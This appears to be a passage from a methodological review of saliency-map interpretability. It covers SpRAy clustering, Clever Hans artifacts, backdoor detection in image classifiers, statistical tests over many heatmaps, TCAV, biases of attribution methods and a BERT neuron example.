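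Large gaps between the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class indicated that the network used several distinct strategies. One was to recognise aeroplanes by the padding. When Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

An earlier inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this. In describing some example maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues even write that the network generally concentrates on the body of the aeroplane. They had also measured how much each class depended on its surroundings, using the ratio

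$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels with positive relevance inside and outside the boxes drawn around the labelled objects. They averaged this ratio over the pictures in each class. The classes that stood out for the network were indoor ones, such as chairs, dining tables and sofas. An average like this can hide a cue that matters in only some pictures. For example, if the ratio is 2 in a tenth of the pictures and 0.2 in the rest, the average is only 0.38.

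It's unclear why the readers missed the padding. They may have looked at too few aeroplane maps (the coverage problem), or they may have seen bright blue strips and taken them for sky (the projection problem). SpRAy helps directly with the coverage problem. It could help with the projection problem only by placing many such maps together, so that a person notices the strips are too uniform to be sky.

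The padding case suggests that clustering can help, but not how often it does. It is also the closest thing here to a comparison of people working with and without clustering, but it was not controlled. The researchers ran SpRAy after the manual inspection, so they may have known the network better by then. More time spent reading maps might also have revealed the padding. Neither Anders and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender made a controlled comparison. A fair one would give two groups of investigators the same network and the same number of hours, give clusters to only one group, and count the right and wrong cues that each group reported.

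### Colours planted in handwritten digits

Researchers can test SpRAy more directly by planting a cue and checking whether the method finds it. Anders and colleagues did this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a version of the dataset in which about 20% of the pictures of that digit had a distinctive colour and all other pictures stayed white. They trained a separate network on each version.

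To find out which networks had learned the cue, they coloured every picture in a validation set. A network that treated the colour as a sign of a 3, for instance, would tend to call any coloured digit a 3. They then used SpRAy to divide the maps for the altered class into two groups, and calculated the separability score, τ.

The score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. In all of these cases except the digit 1, the network clearly relied on the colour. Its accuracy was below 30% on coloured digits, compared with 98 to 99% on ordinary ones, and it tended to assign coloured digits to the class with the planted colour. The score was low for 2 and 4, where the networks had learned the colour barely or not at all.

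The digit 8 was a miss. The network often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but τ was close to zero. The digit 1 was the reverse, with a high score but comparatively little confusion. (The score for 5 was also low, and Anders and colleagues don't discuss that digit separately.)

The result for 1 may still be correct, because colouring other digits only tests whether the colour can override their shape. The network may have used the colour to help it recognise 1s without relying on it enough to classify a coloured 7 as a 1.

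SpRAy detected most of the cues the networks had learned, but the conditions were favourable. The colour appeared in a fifth of the class's pictures, about as often as source tags appear on horse pictures, so the test gives little evidence about whether SpRAy would detect a cue in one picture in a hundred. Anders and colleagues also knew there was one cue and asked for two groups.

They also kept the relevance scores for red, green and blue separate because colour mattered in this experiment. People often add these scores together to draw a heatmap, and an investigator who didn't suspect a colour cue might have done the same and missed the difference between coloured and white digits. The investigator's choice of settings can therefore still hide a cue, even if the program examines every map.

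### Backdoors and Clever Hans artifacts

Anders and colleagues also looked for artifacts without saliency maps, by searching for unusual hidden activations, which are the values that neurons inside the network take for each picture. They used Spectral Signature, which Tran and colleagues developed to detect backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in the training data so that the network gives a chosen label to any picture containing it.

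They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both used the same small patch, three pixels by three. For the backdoor, they added the patch to 10% of all training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to "airplane". For the Clever Hans artifact, they added it to 25% of the real airplane pictures and left the labels alone. The method then gave each picture labelled "airplane" an outlier score:

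$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations for picture $i$, $\bar{a}$ is the average for the class, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most. A picture gets a high score if it lies far from the average along that direction.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the patch scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC was 1.0 (perfect) for the backdoor but barely above 0.5 (guessing) for the Clever Hans artifact.

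Anders and colleagues suggest that this is because of what else is in the pictures. If someone adds the patch to a picture of a frog and labels it "airplane", only the patch supports the label, so it has to outweigh everything that looks like a frog. The picture therefore stands out from the real airplanes. When the patch is added to a picture of an airplane, the airplane itself also supports the label, so the patch need not change the network's activations much.

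The experiment is good evidence that a search for outliers can miss a Clever Hans artifact. Anders and colleagues use it to argue for analysing explanations instead, but they did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so it doesn't show that SpRAy would have done better. There may also have been little to find. The network trained with the artifact classified only 49.1% of unaltered validation pictures correctly, and Anders and colleagues report no check that it had learned to use the patch. At least two of the digit networks barely learned their planted colours, if at all.

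### Checking the ranking of ImageNet classes

Anders and colleagues tested whether ranking the thousand ImageNet classes by their τ scores puts the suspicious ones near the top. They examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged by eye whether each contained a likely Clever Hans artifact. They used these judgements as ground truth but put the term in quotation marks, because the judgements relied on ImageNet's class descriptions and their own "subjective human understanding of the image content".

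The ranking matched their judgements well within the top 20, with a high AUC, but did about as well as guessing in the other two sets. They conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but a low τ does not rule it out.

The conclusion about low scores is well supported. An AUC can't be calculated unless at least one class in the set contains an artifact, so the bottom 20 must have included at least one candidate.

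The conclusion about high scores is less secure. The AUC for the top 20 only measures whether artifacts were concentrated towards the top of those 20 classes. Comparing how many classes in each set contained artifacts would be more useful, but Anders and colleagues say only that artifacts were sporadic in the other two sets. The random set is a fairer test of the whole ranking because it can include classes with any score, and the ranking failed on it. That failure may not mean much either, since the set contained few artifacts. If only 3 of the 63 classes had one, moving one of those 3 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by a third.

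The judgements are open to investigator bias. Anders and colleagues don't say whether they hid the ranking from the people judging the classes, and someone who knows that a class has a high score may search it harder for an artifact. People can also disagree about what counts as an artifact. Their list includes a cutting pattern in pictures of jigsaw puzzles, but one could argue that this pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

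Still, the clusters revealed specific things that nobody had to suspect beforehand. The laptop class had many near-copies of a digitally drawn laptop, seen from the same angle with different patterns on its lid. Some garbage truck pictures shared a watermark, and some carton pictures had Chinese characters across the middle. In a group of pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl), the maps were bright on the heads of the mannequins wearing them.

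Not all of these artifacts had a large effect on the network's accuracy. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 of the classes and then inserted each artifact into every validation picture. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters clearly reduced it. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which somewhat surprised them. The watermark may still help the network recognise trucks without being enough to make it mistake other things for them. A distinct group of maps with a bright watermark is therefore only a reason to run an intervention test.

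Even within a suspicious class, the artifact may not be in the most distinct group. Anders and colleagues divided each of three classes into 32 groups and ranked them by how much they contributed to τ. For laptops, the first group contained the digitally drawn pictures, and for mountain bikes it contained pictures with a grey border and a watermark. For swimming trunks, the first two groups showed swimming trunks with no visible artifact. Only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, looked suspicious.

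An investigator who checked only the first group in each class would have missed it. Checking the first three groups in all thousand classes would mean examining 3,000 groups, and checking all 32 would mean 32,000. These totals cover only one layer of the network, but the swimming trunks class separated best at an inner layer and the other two classes at the input.

Anders and colleagues classify this group as a Clever Hans artifact because an upper body should not count as evidence of swimming trunks. They conclude from this case that people still have to make the final decision.

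### Recovering groups with known labels

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting networks that rely on misleading cues. Most of these methods require labels showing which pictures contain the cue. They therefore used SpRAy to label the pictures and compared its labels with the true ones.

The experiments used five collections of pictures, each with two classes. Four of the collections had 1,000 pictures each, selected to control how often the cue appeared. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of pictures, leaving ten exceptions in each class. For example, all but ten smiling faces had a bold watermark, and all but ten non-smiling faces had a faint one. In the asymmetric version, class A was split evenly between the two forms of the cue, and only class B had a rare group of ten. The fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, kept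 its natural imbalance.

The table shows how well SpRAy recovered the rare groups. Delzer and Bender report accuracy as the percentage of pictures in each SpRAy group that belonged there, and the last column converts this to a number of pictures.

| Pictures and misleading cue | Version and class | True size of rare group | Pictures SpRAy put in it | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares: background brightness | Symmetric, A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
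| | Symmetric, B | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| | Asymmetric, B | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling or not: boldness of a watermark | Symmetric, A | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | Symmetric, B | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| | Asymmetric, B | 10 | No usable labels | |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue: colour cast from the hospital | Symmetric, A | 10 | No usable labels | |
| | Symmetric, B | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| | Asymmetric, B | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Blond or not: gender | Both versions | 10 in each rare group | No usable labels | |
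| Stage of ovarian follicle: size | Natural, A | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| | Natural, B | 114 | 145 | 92 |

(The text of the study says that the symmetric version of the smiling faces gave no usable labels, but its tables report results for that version and leave out the asymmetric one.)

SpRAy did very well on the squares, but much less well on most of the others. Among the 500 faces that weren't smiling, it put 30 in the rare group, 24 of them wrongly. Its overall accuracy of about 94% on these faces would hide this failure, even though calling every watermark faint would have been right 98% of the time.

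SpRAy also had difficulty when neither colour cast was rare. In the asymmetric tissue pictures, it found nine of the ten exceptions in class B. But in class A, where the two colour casts were equally common, its two groups were only 71.3% and 64.5% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These labels also took a lot of human work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms on the spectral embedding, but these almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on scatter plots after trying many settings. They knew what the cue was and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. The table therefore shows what people who already knew the cue achieved with SpRAy.

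Drawing groups by hand can also bring back the projection problem. One of the two plotting methods, UMAP, often split the largest group into several pieces. Someone who expects two strategies can ignore these splits, but someone who doesn't know how many to expect may mistake each piece for a separate strategy.

Labelling every picture correctly is harder than noticing that a cue exists. SpRAy put 12 smiling faces in the rare group, and seven of them had unusually faint watermarks, so an investigator who saw them might well guess the cue. Poor labels are a bigger problem for correcting the network than for noticing the cue. One correction method raised accuracy on the symmetric smiling faces, averaged over the four groups, from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's.

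### Why some cues are hard to separate

Ten pictures that share a cue may have little else in common. Ten smiling people, for example, differ in their faces, hair and backgrounds, and their maps may differ too. Delzer and Bender suggest that their rare groups were often too small and varied to produce a consistent pattern. The neighbour graph can also make groups this small hard to separate.

Small samples also contain chance patterns. A few tissue pictures from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and all of them happened to be in the same class. SpRAy grouped these pictures instead of separating them by colour cast. In the blond-hair pictures, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

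Delzer and Bender count these results as unsatisfactory because they needed labels for the cues they had chosen. But they suspect that the background had become linked to hair colour in their sample, so the network may have been using it. They had no true labels for the background and left the question open. If the network did use it, SpRAy had found an unexpected cue, as it is supposed to do, even though a test that counts only the intended cue would treat the result as a failure.

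Clustering can also have trouble with complicated cues. A person's gender, for example, doesn't show in any single place in a picture. A network might use a beard in one picture, makeup in another and a hairstyle in a third, so the maps that reflect this cue may not look alike. The watermark is always in the same corner, but its boldness varies continuously, so there may be no clear gap between the maps for faint and bold watermarks. A source tag is easier to cluster because it is either present or absent.

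SpRAy may also have failed on gender partly because the network relied on it less. In the symmetric version, the network still classified 38.2% of its worst group correctly, compared with 1.8% for the squares. Weaker reliance doesn't explain the failure on watermarks. In the asymmetric version, the network's fault was severe, with only 1% of its worst group classified correctly, and SpRAy still gave no usable labels.

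The best layer varies too. Delzer and Bender separated the squares most clearly at an intermediate layer, while the other usable labels mostly came from one of the last two layers they tried. They found these layers by trial and error. Looking at the heatmaps did little to help them choose settings, because clear maps of faces often led to poor groups, while unattractive maps of squares often led to good ones.

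Clustering can also miss a cue because the cue is too common. SpRAy groups maps by their differences, so if a network uses the same cue in nearly every picture of a class, there may be no separate group to notice. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all ships by the water, and Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this by reading individual maps and by averaging them. Delzer and Bender's example heatmaps for the smiling faces plainly highlight the watermark, so a reader could have spotted it after a few maps, even though SpRAy did not separate the pictures well by that cue.

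## How can a claim about many saliency maps be tested statistically?

An investigator may conclude from reading a few maps or looking through a cluster that "the model looks at the corner". A statistical test can check a version of this claim on every map. The investigator has to replace "looks at" with a number and work out what that number would be if the corner were no different from the rest of the image.

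### Testing the corner

Suppose the claim is about the lower left corner. The investigator first fixes the corner's boundaries, for example as a square one fifth as wide and one fifth as high as the picture. They then calculate the corner's share of relevance in each image:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in C} R_p^{+}}{\sum_{p} R_p^{+}}$$

where $C$ is the set of pixels in the corner and $R_p^{+}$ is the score of pixel $p$ in image $i$, with negative scores set to zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that relevance scores can simply be added up over a region. Leaving negative scores in would make the share hard to interpret. If the corner scored 6 and the rest of the picture scored −5, for example, the corner's share would be 600%. The cost of dropping them is that the test ignores evidence against the predicted class.

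A share of 8% means little without a comparison. The lower right corner is a matched control, with the same size and the same distance from the centre as the lower left, so the investigator can count the images in which the left corner has the larger share. This is a better comparison than the 4% of the picture that the corner covers, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so most corners probably get a share below 4%.

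If neither corner is special, each image is like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the left corner wins in 31 of 40 images. A two-sided sign test gives the probability of a result at least this uneven in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=31}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.0007$$

This would be strong evidence if the investigator had tested only one region. If they tested 20 unremarkable regions at the usual threshold of 0.05, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. With 20 regions, the corner's p-value becomes 0.014, which is still below 0.05. It rises to 0.07 with 100 regions, and to 0.27 if the investigator tested every cell of a 20 × 20 grid, like the one SpRAy uses.

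Regions that the investigator rejected by eye also count as comparisons. Someone who notices a bright corner while glancing through thirty maps has informally compared it with every other part of the picture. Nobody knows how many comparisons that involved, so a test of the corner on the same thirty maps can't be properly corrected for multiple comparisons. The simplest solution is to find the corner in one set of images and test it in another. The investigator then tests only one region and needs no correction.

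The Bonferroni correction is strict, and researchers who test many regions often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the regions they report. The usual procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. The researcher then reports the first $k$ regions. With 100 regions and $q = 0.05$, the corner's 0.0007 fails by itself, because the limit for the first rank is 0.0005. If a second region has a p-value of 0.0009, both pass, because the limit for the second rank is 0.001.

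A test like this uses every map and prevents investigators from counting a vaguely bright corner as support, so it helps with the coverage problem and part of the projection problem. However, it can only test regions that somebody lists, and it only concerns location, so it can't distinguish a horse's head from its bridle.

The images also have to be independent. Forty near-identical images, like the digitally drawn laptops in ImageNet, are closer to one observation than to forty. Forty maps of one network are evidence about that network only, so a claim about networks trained in a certain way requires maps from several such networks.

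### Which parts of the brain does a network use?

Brain imaging suits this kind of test because standard atlases already divide the brain into regions. In *Neural decoding of Aristotle tactile illusion using deep learning-based fMRI classification* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), thirty people lay in a scanner with two fingers crossed while an experimenter touched them with small wooden balls. One ball between crossed fingers feels like two, which is the Aristotle illusion, and two balls on the outer sides feel like one, which is the reverse illusion.

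The researchers trained networks to classify the brain scans by what people said they felt. The best network distinguished the Aristotle illusion from the reverse illusion with 68.4% accuracy, and detected whether the reverse illusion was present with 80.1% accuracy. They then made Grad-CAM maps, divided each into 120 atlas regions and averaged the saliency in each region for each participant.

They compared each region with the average over all regions and participants, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, so larger differences count for more, unlike in a sign test. After false-discovery correction, seven regions differed significantly from the average in the first task and five in the second. These included parietal regions in both tasks and the primary somatosensory cortex in the first, as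 Lee and colleagues had predicted.

Fixing the regions in advance and correcting for all 120 is good practice, but the comparison with the overall average is weak. Unless every region has the same saliency, some must be above average, even in a network with random weights. The test shows that the pattern is consistent across people, but the network's design or the typical shape of a scan might also produce a consistent pattern. A better control would be the same region's saliency in a network trained on shuffled labels.

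The test also can't show what information the network used within a region. The researchers divided the scans by trial, so scans of the same person could appear in both the training and the validation data. If some participants felt the reverse illusion much more often than others, a network could do well partly by recognising individual brains. I know of no result in the study that rules this out, and consistent saliency wouldn't rule it out either.

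Some of the significant regions were unexpected, such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole, and Lee and colleagues explain them with earlier findings about touch. These explanations may be right, but researchers have linked most parts of the brain to many functions, so it is easy to find a reason after the fact. The statistical test does not assess these explanations, so the regions they predicted are better evidence.

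### Comparing group maps with independent evidence

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, checked summaries of many maps against evidence that did not come from a network. They used three sets of brain scans. In one, 44 people looked at pictures of faces, places, tools and body parts, and the networks had to identify which kind each person was seeing. The researchers tested the networks on scans from people left out of training.

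They trained ten networks on each dataset and applied nine attribution methods. For each method, they combined the maps within each person and then across people to get one group map per mental state. They compared the group maps with a standard analysis, which checks each voxel (a small volume of the brain) separately for changes in activity, and with a meta-analysis based on 13,459 publications.

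Their measure of similarity was mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the values of the two maps at the same voxel. It is zero if knowing one value tells you nothing about the other. Thomas and colleagues chose it because a network can also identify a mental state from voxels that are unusually inactive. An attribution map might then score both very active and very inactive voxels highly, which an ordinary correlation could miss. (Correlations gave the same pattern of results here.)

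Methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each voxel, such as the gradient and guided backpropagation, matched the independent brain evidence best. The researchers then tested faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero and counting how many they had to remove before the network did no better than guessing. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods did better on this test, although they matched the brain evidence less well.

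Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Suppose two neighbouring voxels always become active together when someone sees a face. The standard analysis will mark both, but a network can do equally well using only one, and a faithful map of that network will mark only that one.

On this evidence, anyone who chooses an attribution method because its group maps look anatomically sensible would tend to choose a less faithful one. Averaging over many people makes a map more stable, but the map can still be plausible without being faithful. Thomas and colleagues recommend the sensitivity-based methods only to researchers who are interested in the brain and use the network as a tool. They recommend methods such as integrated gradients for studying the network itself.

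### Game objects in Breakout

The regions don't have to stay in one place. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the wall while networks learned to play Breakout. For each object $O$, they calculated its relative relevance:

$$\rho_O = \frac{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p \in O} R_p}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} R_p}$$

where $|O|$ is the number of pixels in the object and $N$ is the number in the whole frame. A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. Dividing by size matters because the objects are small. In a frame of 84 × 84 pixels, a ball of four pixels with 1% of the relevance has a relative relevance of about 18.

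Early in training, relevance concentrated on the ball. The paddle became more relevant as the network learned to aim, and the tunnel became more relevant late in training. Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted six training runs and their average, and interpreted the change as the network developing strategic behaviour.

This is better evidence than a single striking heatmap, because the game defines the objects and the runs are separate. Each curve also starts with an untrained network, which serves as a baseline. But the independent observations are the six runs, not the thousands of frames, so even if the tunnel's relevance rose in every run, a two-sided sign test would give only p ≈ 0.03. Every stage of training should also be evaluated on the same frames, because a better player reaches more positions with a tunnel in them.

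The curves show when a region became relevant, but they don't establish that the network recognises tunnels. Atrey and colleagues challenged that interpretation by moving the wall.

### The score for concept activation vectors

An investigator may want to test a property such as stripes, which has no fixed location. Concept activation vectors represent such a property as a direction in the network's internal space. Kim and colleagues measure how the output for class $k$ responds to a small step in that direction:

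$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the internal representation of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ is the function that turns it into the score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ is the direction for concept $C$. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the gradient for a zebra picture is (2, −1) and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" makes the network more confident that the picture shows a zebra.

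The score for a whole class is the fraction of its images with a positive response:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images in the class. If 83 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive response, the score is 0.83. It ignores the size of the responses, so 83 tiny ones count as much as 83 large ones.

A high score can also be meaningless, because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. If all zebra pictures had the same gradient, a random direction would score either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a single score of 1 would not be evidence that the concept matters.

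Kim and colleagues recalculate the concept's direction many times, typically 500, each time contrasting the concept with different random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the average expected for random directions. This removed a misleading result for zebras, in which "dotted" had scored highly at one layer. Among the concept directions that passed the test, "striped" was consistently the most important.

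The score also performed well in an experiment with captioned pictures, where the researchers knew the correct answer. As the captions became less reliable, networks relied more on the picture of a cucumber, and the score for the picture rose accordingly.

Still, the p-value needs careful interpretation because it depends on the number of runs, which the investigator chooses. Suppose the average score is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With 50 runs, p is about 0.35, and with 500 it is about 0.003. The network and the concept are the same in both cases, so the size of the score matters more than its significance.

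All 500 runs also use the same pictures of the concept. If every "striped" picture showed fabric, the direction could partly represent fabric, and repeating the calculation would not reveal this. Kim and colleagues found that the pictures of stripes closest to their "CEO" direction showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs of CEOs. A concept's name therefore describes what the investigator meant to collect, which may differ from what the direction represents, so the projection problem can still arise.

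Their correction accounts for only two hypotheses. Someone who tries 20 concepts at ten layers runs 200 tests, for which a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00025.

### What averages hide

All of these methods summarise many images, and a summary can remove what the investigator is looking for. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, individual heatmaps showed a network relying on the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third. The average heatmap was simply brightest in the centre, because the ships were there.

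A test can miss a cue for the same reason. Suppose 8 of 40 horse pictures have a source tag in the lower left corner and the classifier relies on it heavily. The left corner has higher saliency than the right in those eight pictures and in half of the other 32, which makes 24 of 40. The sign test gives p ≈ 0.27, so it misses the cue. The Wilcoxon test does better because the tagged pictures have the largest differences, but its p-value is still about 0.05. With 400 pictures in the same proportions, the sign test would give p < 0.0001.

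Plotting the shares for all the images would help even with 40 images, since eight would lie far from the rest. The investigator can also cluster the maps first and test each group separately. But if the clustering program grouped maps because their corners were bright, a test on the same maps is bound to find bright corners. The investigator has to assign new images to the groups without using the corner, or test the cue in some other way.

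Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, preserve some of the variation by averaging maps in groups. They sort the maps by how much of their positive relevance falls in the correct place, then average the best 2%, the next 3%, and so on down to the worst 2%. They found that most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed a lot at the extremes, which a single average would have hidden. If there is no known correct place, an investigator could instead sort the maps by the share of positive relevance that falls in the corner.

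### When the attribution method makes the same mistake every time

Averaging over many saliency maps reduces random errors. But if an attribution method favours the same kind of feature in every image, adding images only makes the mistaken result look more certain.

Rao and colleagues created a test in which some relevance scores must be wrong. They arranged four pictures in a 2 × 2 grid and modified the network so that each classification could depend on only one of them. Two opposite corners held pictures of the same class, such as two dogs. Some saliency methods gave relevance to the second dog even though it could not have affected the classification of the first. A group map made with such a method would mark things that look like the class whether or not the network had used them.

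*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that attribution methods mostly highlight visually conspicuous features, whether or not those features inform the task. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs and training 25 networks on each. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, it never appeared.

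The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when tested on pictures from the second version. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. As in the Breakout study, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the region by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, for all three kinds of network. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2 or 3%.

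That small difference still had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, which shows that a very low p-value doesn't imply a large effect. A test comparing the watermarked region with a matched control would probably have found a significant difference for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks.

An edge detector, which uses no network, also gave watermarked regions higher scores. The results also depended on how the computer stored colours. When the researchers reversed the numbers so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks, three of the five methods gave the bright watermark lower scores than the same area without it. Two of these were integrated gradients, though only for networks that had seen watermarks in training, and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that adds ε to the denominator. Lower scores make sense for methods that behave like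 the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, because the reversal made the watermark's values small.

The experiment is strong evidence that a bright region doesn't establish that a network learned to use it as a cue. It is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful. Networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when it appeared on test pictures, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark was affecting their output and a faithful map should give it some importance. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on the second version may also have used the watermarked pixels to work out what was underneath.

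They also used one type of network, with default settings for each method, and ignored the signs of the scores. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" should differ from one whose output is merely disrupted by it, and part of that difference may have been in the signs. But investigators commonly look at a bright patch without considering its sign, so the results apply to much ordinary practice.

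The source-tag finding survives this criticism because the researchers cut out and pasted in the tag, and did not rely on the heatmap alone.

Attribution methods for text have similar problems. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained language models on sequences of 20 random tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, so the models did no better than chance. They then recorded the position of the token that each attribution method scored highest in each of 1,000 test sequences. Without bias, each position should come first about 5% of the time.

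They trained ten copies of each of two models and measured how far the results were from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66 for one model because it was strongly biased towards the beginning. Integrated gradients scored only 0.16 for the same model, but it was biased towards full stops over commas.

Some of this bias could come from the models, since they were pretrained on ordinary text and might respond more to the first token. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so at least some methods must have added their own bias. An investigator who found that a model "focuses on the start of the sentence" in 1,000 texts might therefore be describing the attribution method.

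Kamp and colleagues also tested ordinary English, with a control for position. They took groups of three sentences, each expressing a cause, and presented each group in all six possible orders, so the most important sentence should come first, second and last equally often. For one model, the methods slightly favoured the last position. Mirroring photographs would provide a similar control for the lower left corner, provided the network classifies the mirrored pictures equally well.

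### Choosing a baseline

These objections require different baselines. If the corner might be bright because of edges or strong colours, the investigator can apply an edge detector to the same pictures, or make maps of a network with random weights. Suppose the left corner is brighter than the right in 31 of 40 images for the trained network and in 29 of 40 for the random one. Most of the original result would then have nothing to do with training, even though its p-value was 0.0007. To test for an effect of training, the investigator can compare the two maps of each image and check whether the corner's share of the brightness is higher in the trained network's map than in the baseline map.

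A network trained on shuffled labels is a closer match to a properly trained network than one with random weights, because it has adapted to the same pictures. Thomas and colleagues used both kinds of comparison network. Their shuffled-label networks memorised between 76 and 95% of their training labels but stayed close to chance on new scans. Maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and two other methods differed most between the shuffled-label and properly trained networks. However, a large difference doesn't prove that a method is faithful, as the dispute over randomisation tests showed.

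Neither baseline can show that the network treats the corner as a sign of the class. A network trained on the correct labels could be sensitive to tags just because they cover something useful. The best baseline here is a network retrained on data in which tags are equally common in every class, as in the second version of the watermark experiment. If the corner is just as bright in that network's maps, the brightness is not evidence that the original network learned a shortcut.

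To use retraining as a test, the investigator must already suspect the tag, know which pictures contain it and be able to train the network again. The investigator must also train several networks, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starts can also produce different maps. Retraining therefore suits a final check of a specific claim better than a search for unknown cues.

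### Questions that need an intervention test

To find out whether the output depends on the corner, the investigator has to change the corner and run the model again, because no baseline for saliency maps can settle that. The statistical test can stay the same. In each of the 40 images, they cover the left corner, record how much the score for "horse" falls, and do the same with the right corner. They then count how often covering the left corner causes the larger fall.

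The investigator can also test whether a network relies on a feature without any maps, by measuring how performance changes when the feature no longer matches the class. In the cat and dog experiment, the maps were nearly the same whether or not the watermark had been informative during training. But the networks that had learned to rely on the watermark lost 13 points of AUC when it stopped matching the class.

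Intervention tests can introduce their own errors. In the brain-imaging benchmark, accuracy sometimes fell below chance after the researchers set voxels to zero. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the altered scans resembled a different mental state. Similarly, a grey square over a corner adds edges not in the photograph. Covering a matched control region helps because it adds the same kind of edges. Several fillings are also worth trying, such as a blurred copy or a patch of the surrounding background.

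A small effect is also hard to interpret. If a picture contains both a horse and a source tag, and either is enough for the classifier, covering the tag may barely change the score, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores tags. Pasting the tag onto pictures without horses would reveal the dependence. In the random sequences of punctuation, the models had learned nothing useful from any token, so removing the token ranked most important changed the output very little, whichever attribution method ranked it. The two standard removal tests that Kamp and colleagues used therefore failed to identify the plain gradient as the most biased method.

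## Do language models that describe a model's features escape human bias?

Someone has to write a description of what a network has learned before a statistical test can check it. For a single neuron, investigators usually run many inputs through the network, pick out those that make the neuron most active, and name whatever these inputs seem to share. People named the concepts in PCX in a similar way. Both parts of investigator bias can enter here, because the investigator sees perhaps ten inputs out of hundreds of thousands and is likely to notice properties they already have a word for.

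Language models that describe features don't get tired, and their work is easy to record. But they usually start from the same kind of examples as people do, and even their best-scoring descriptions have often failed on other inputs.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activity of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels through the model.

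Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and reported events such as an air battle. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. An investigator who saw only the Quora questions would probably have called it a song neuron.

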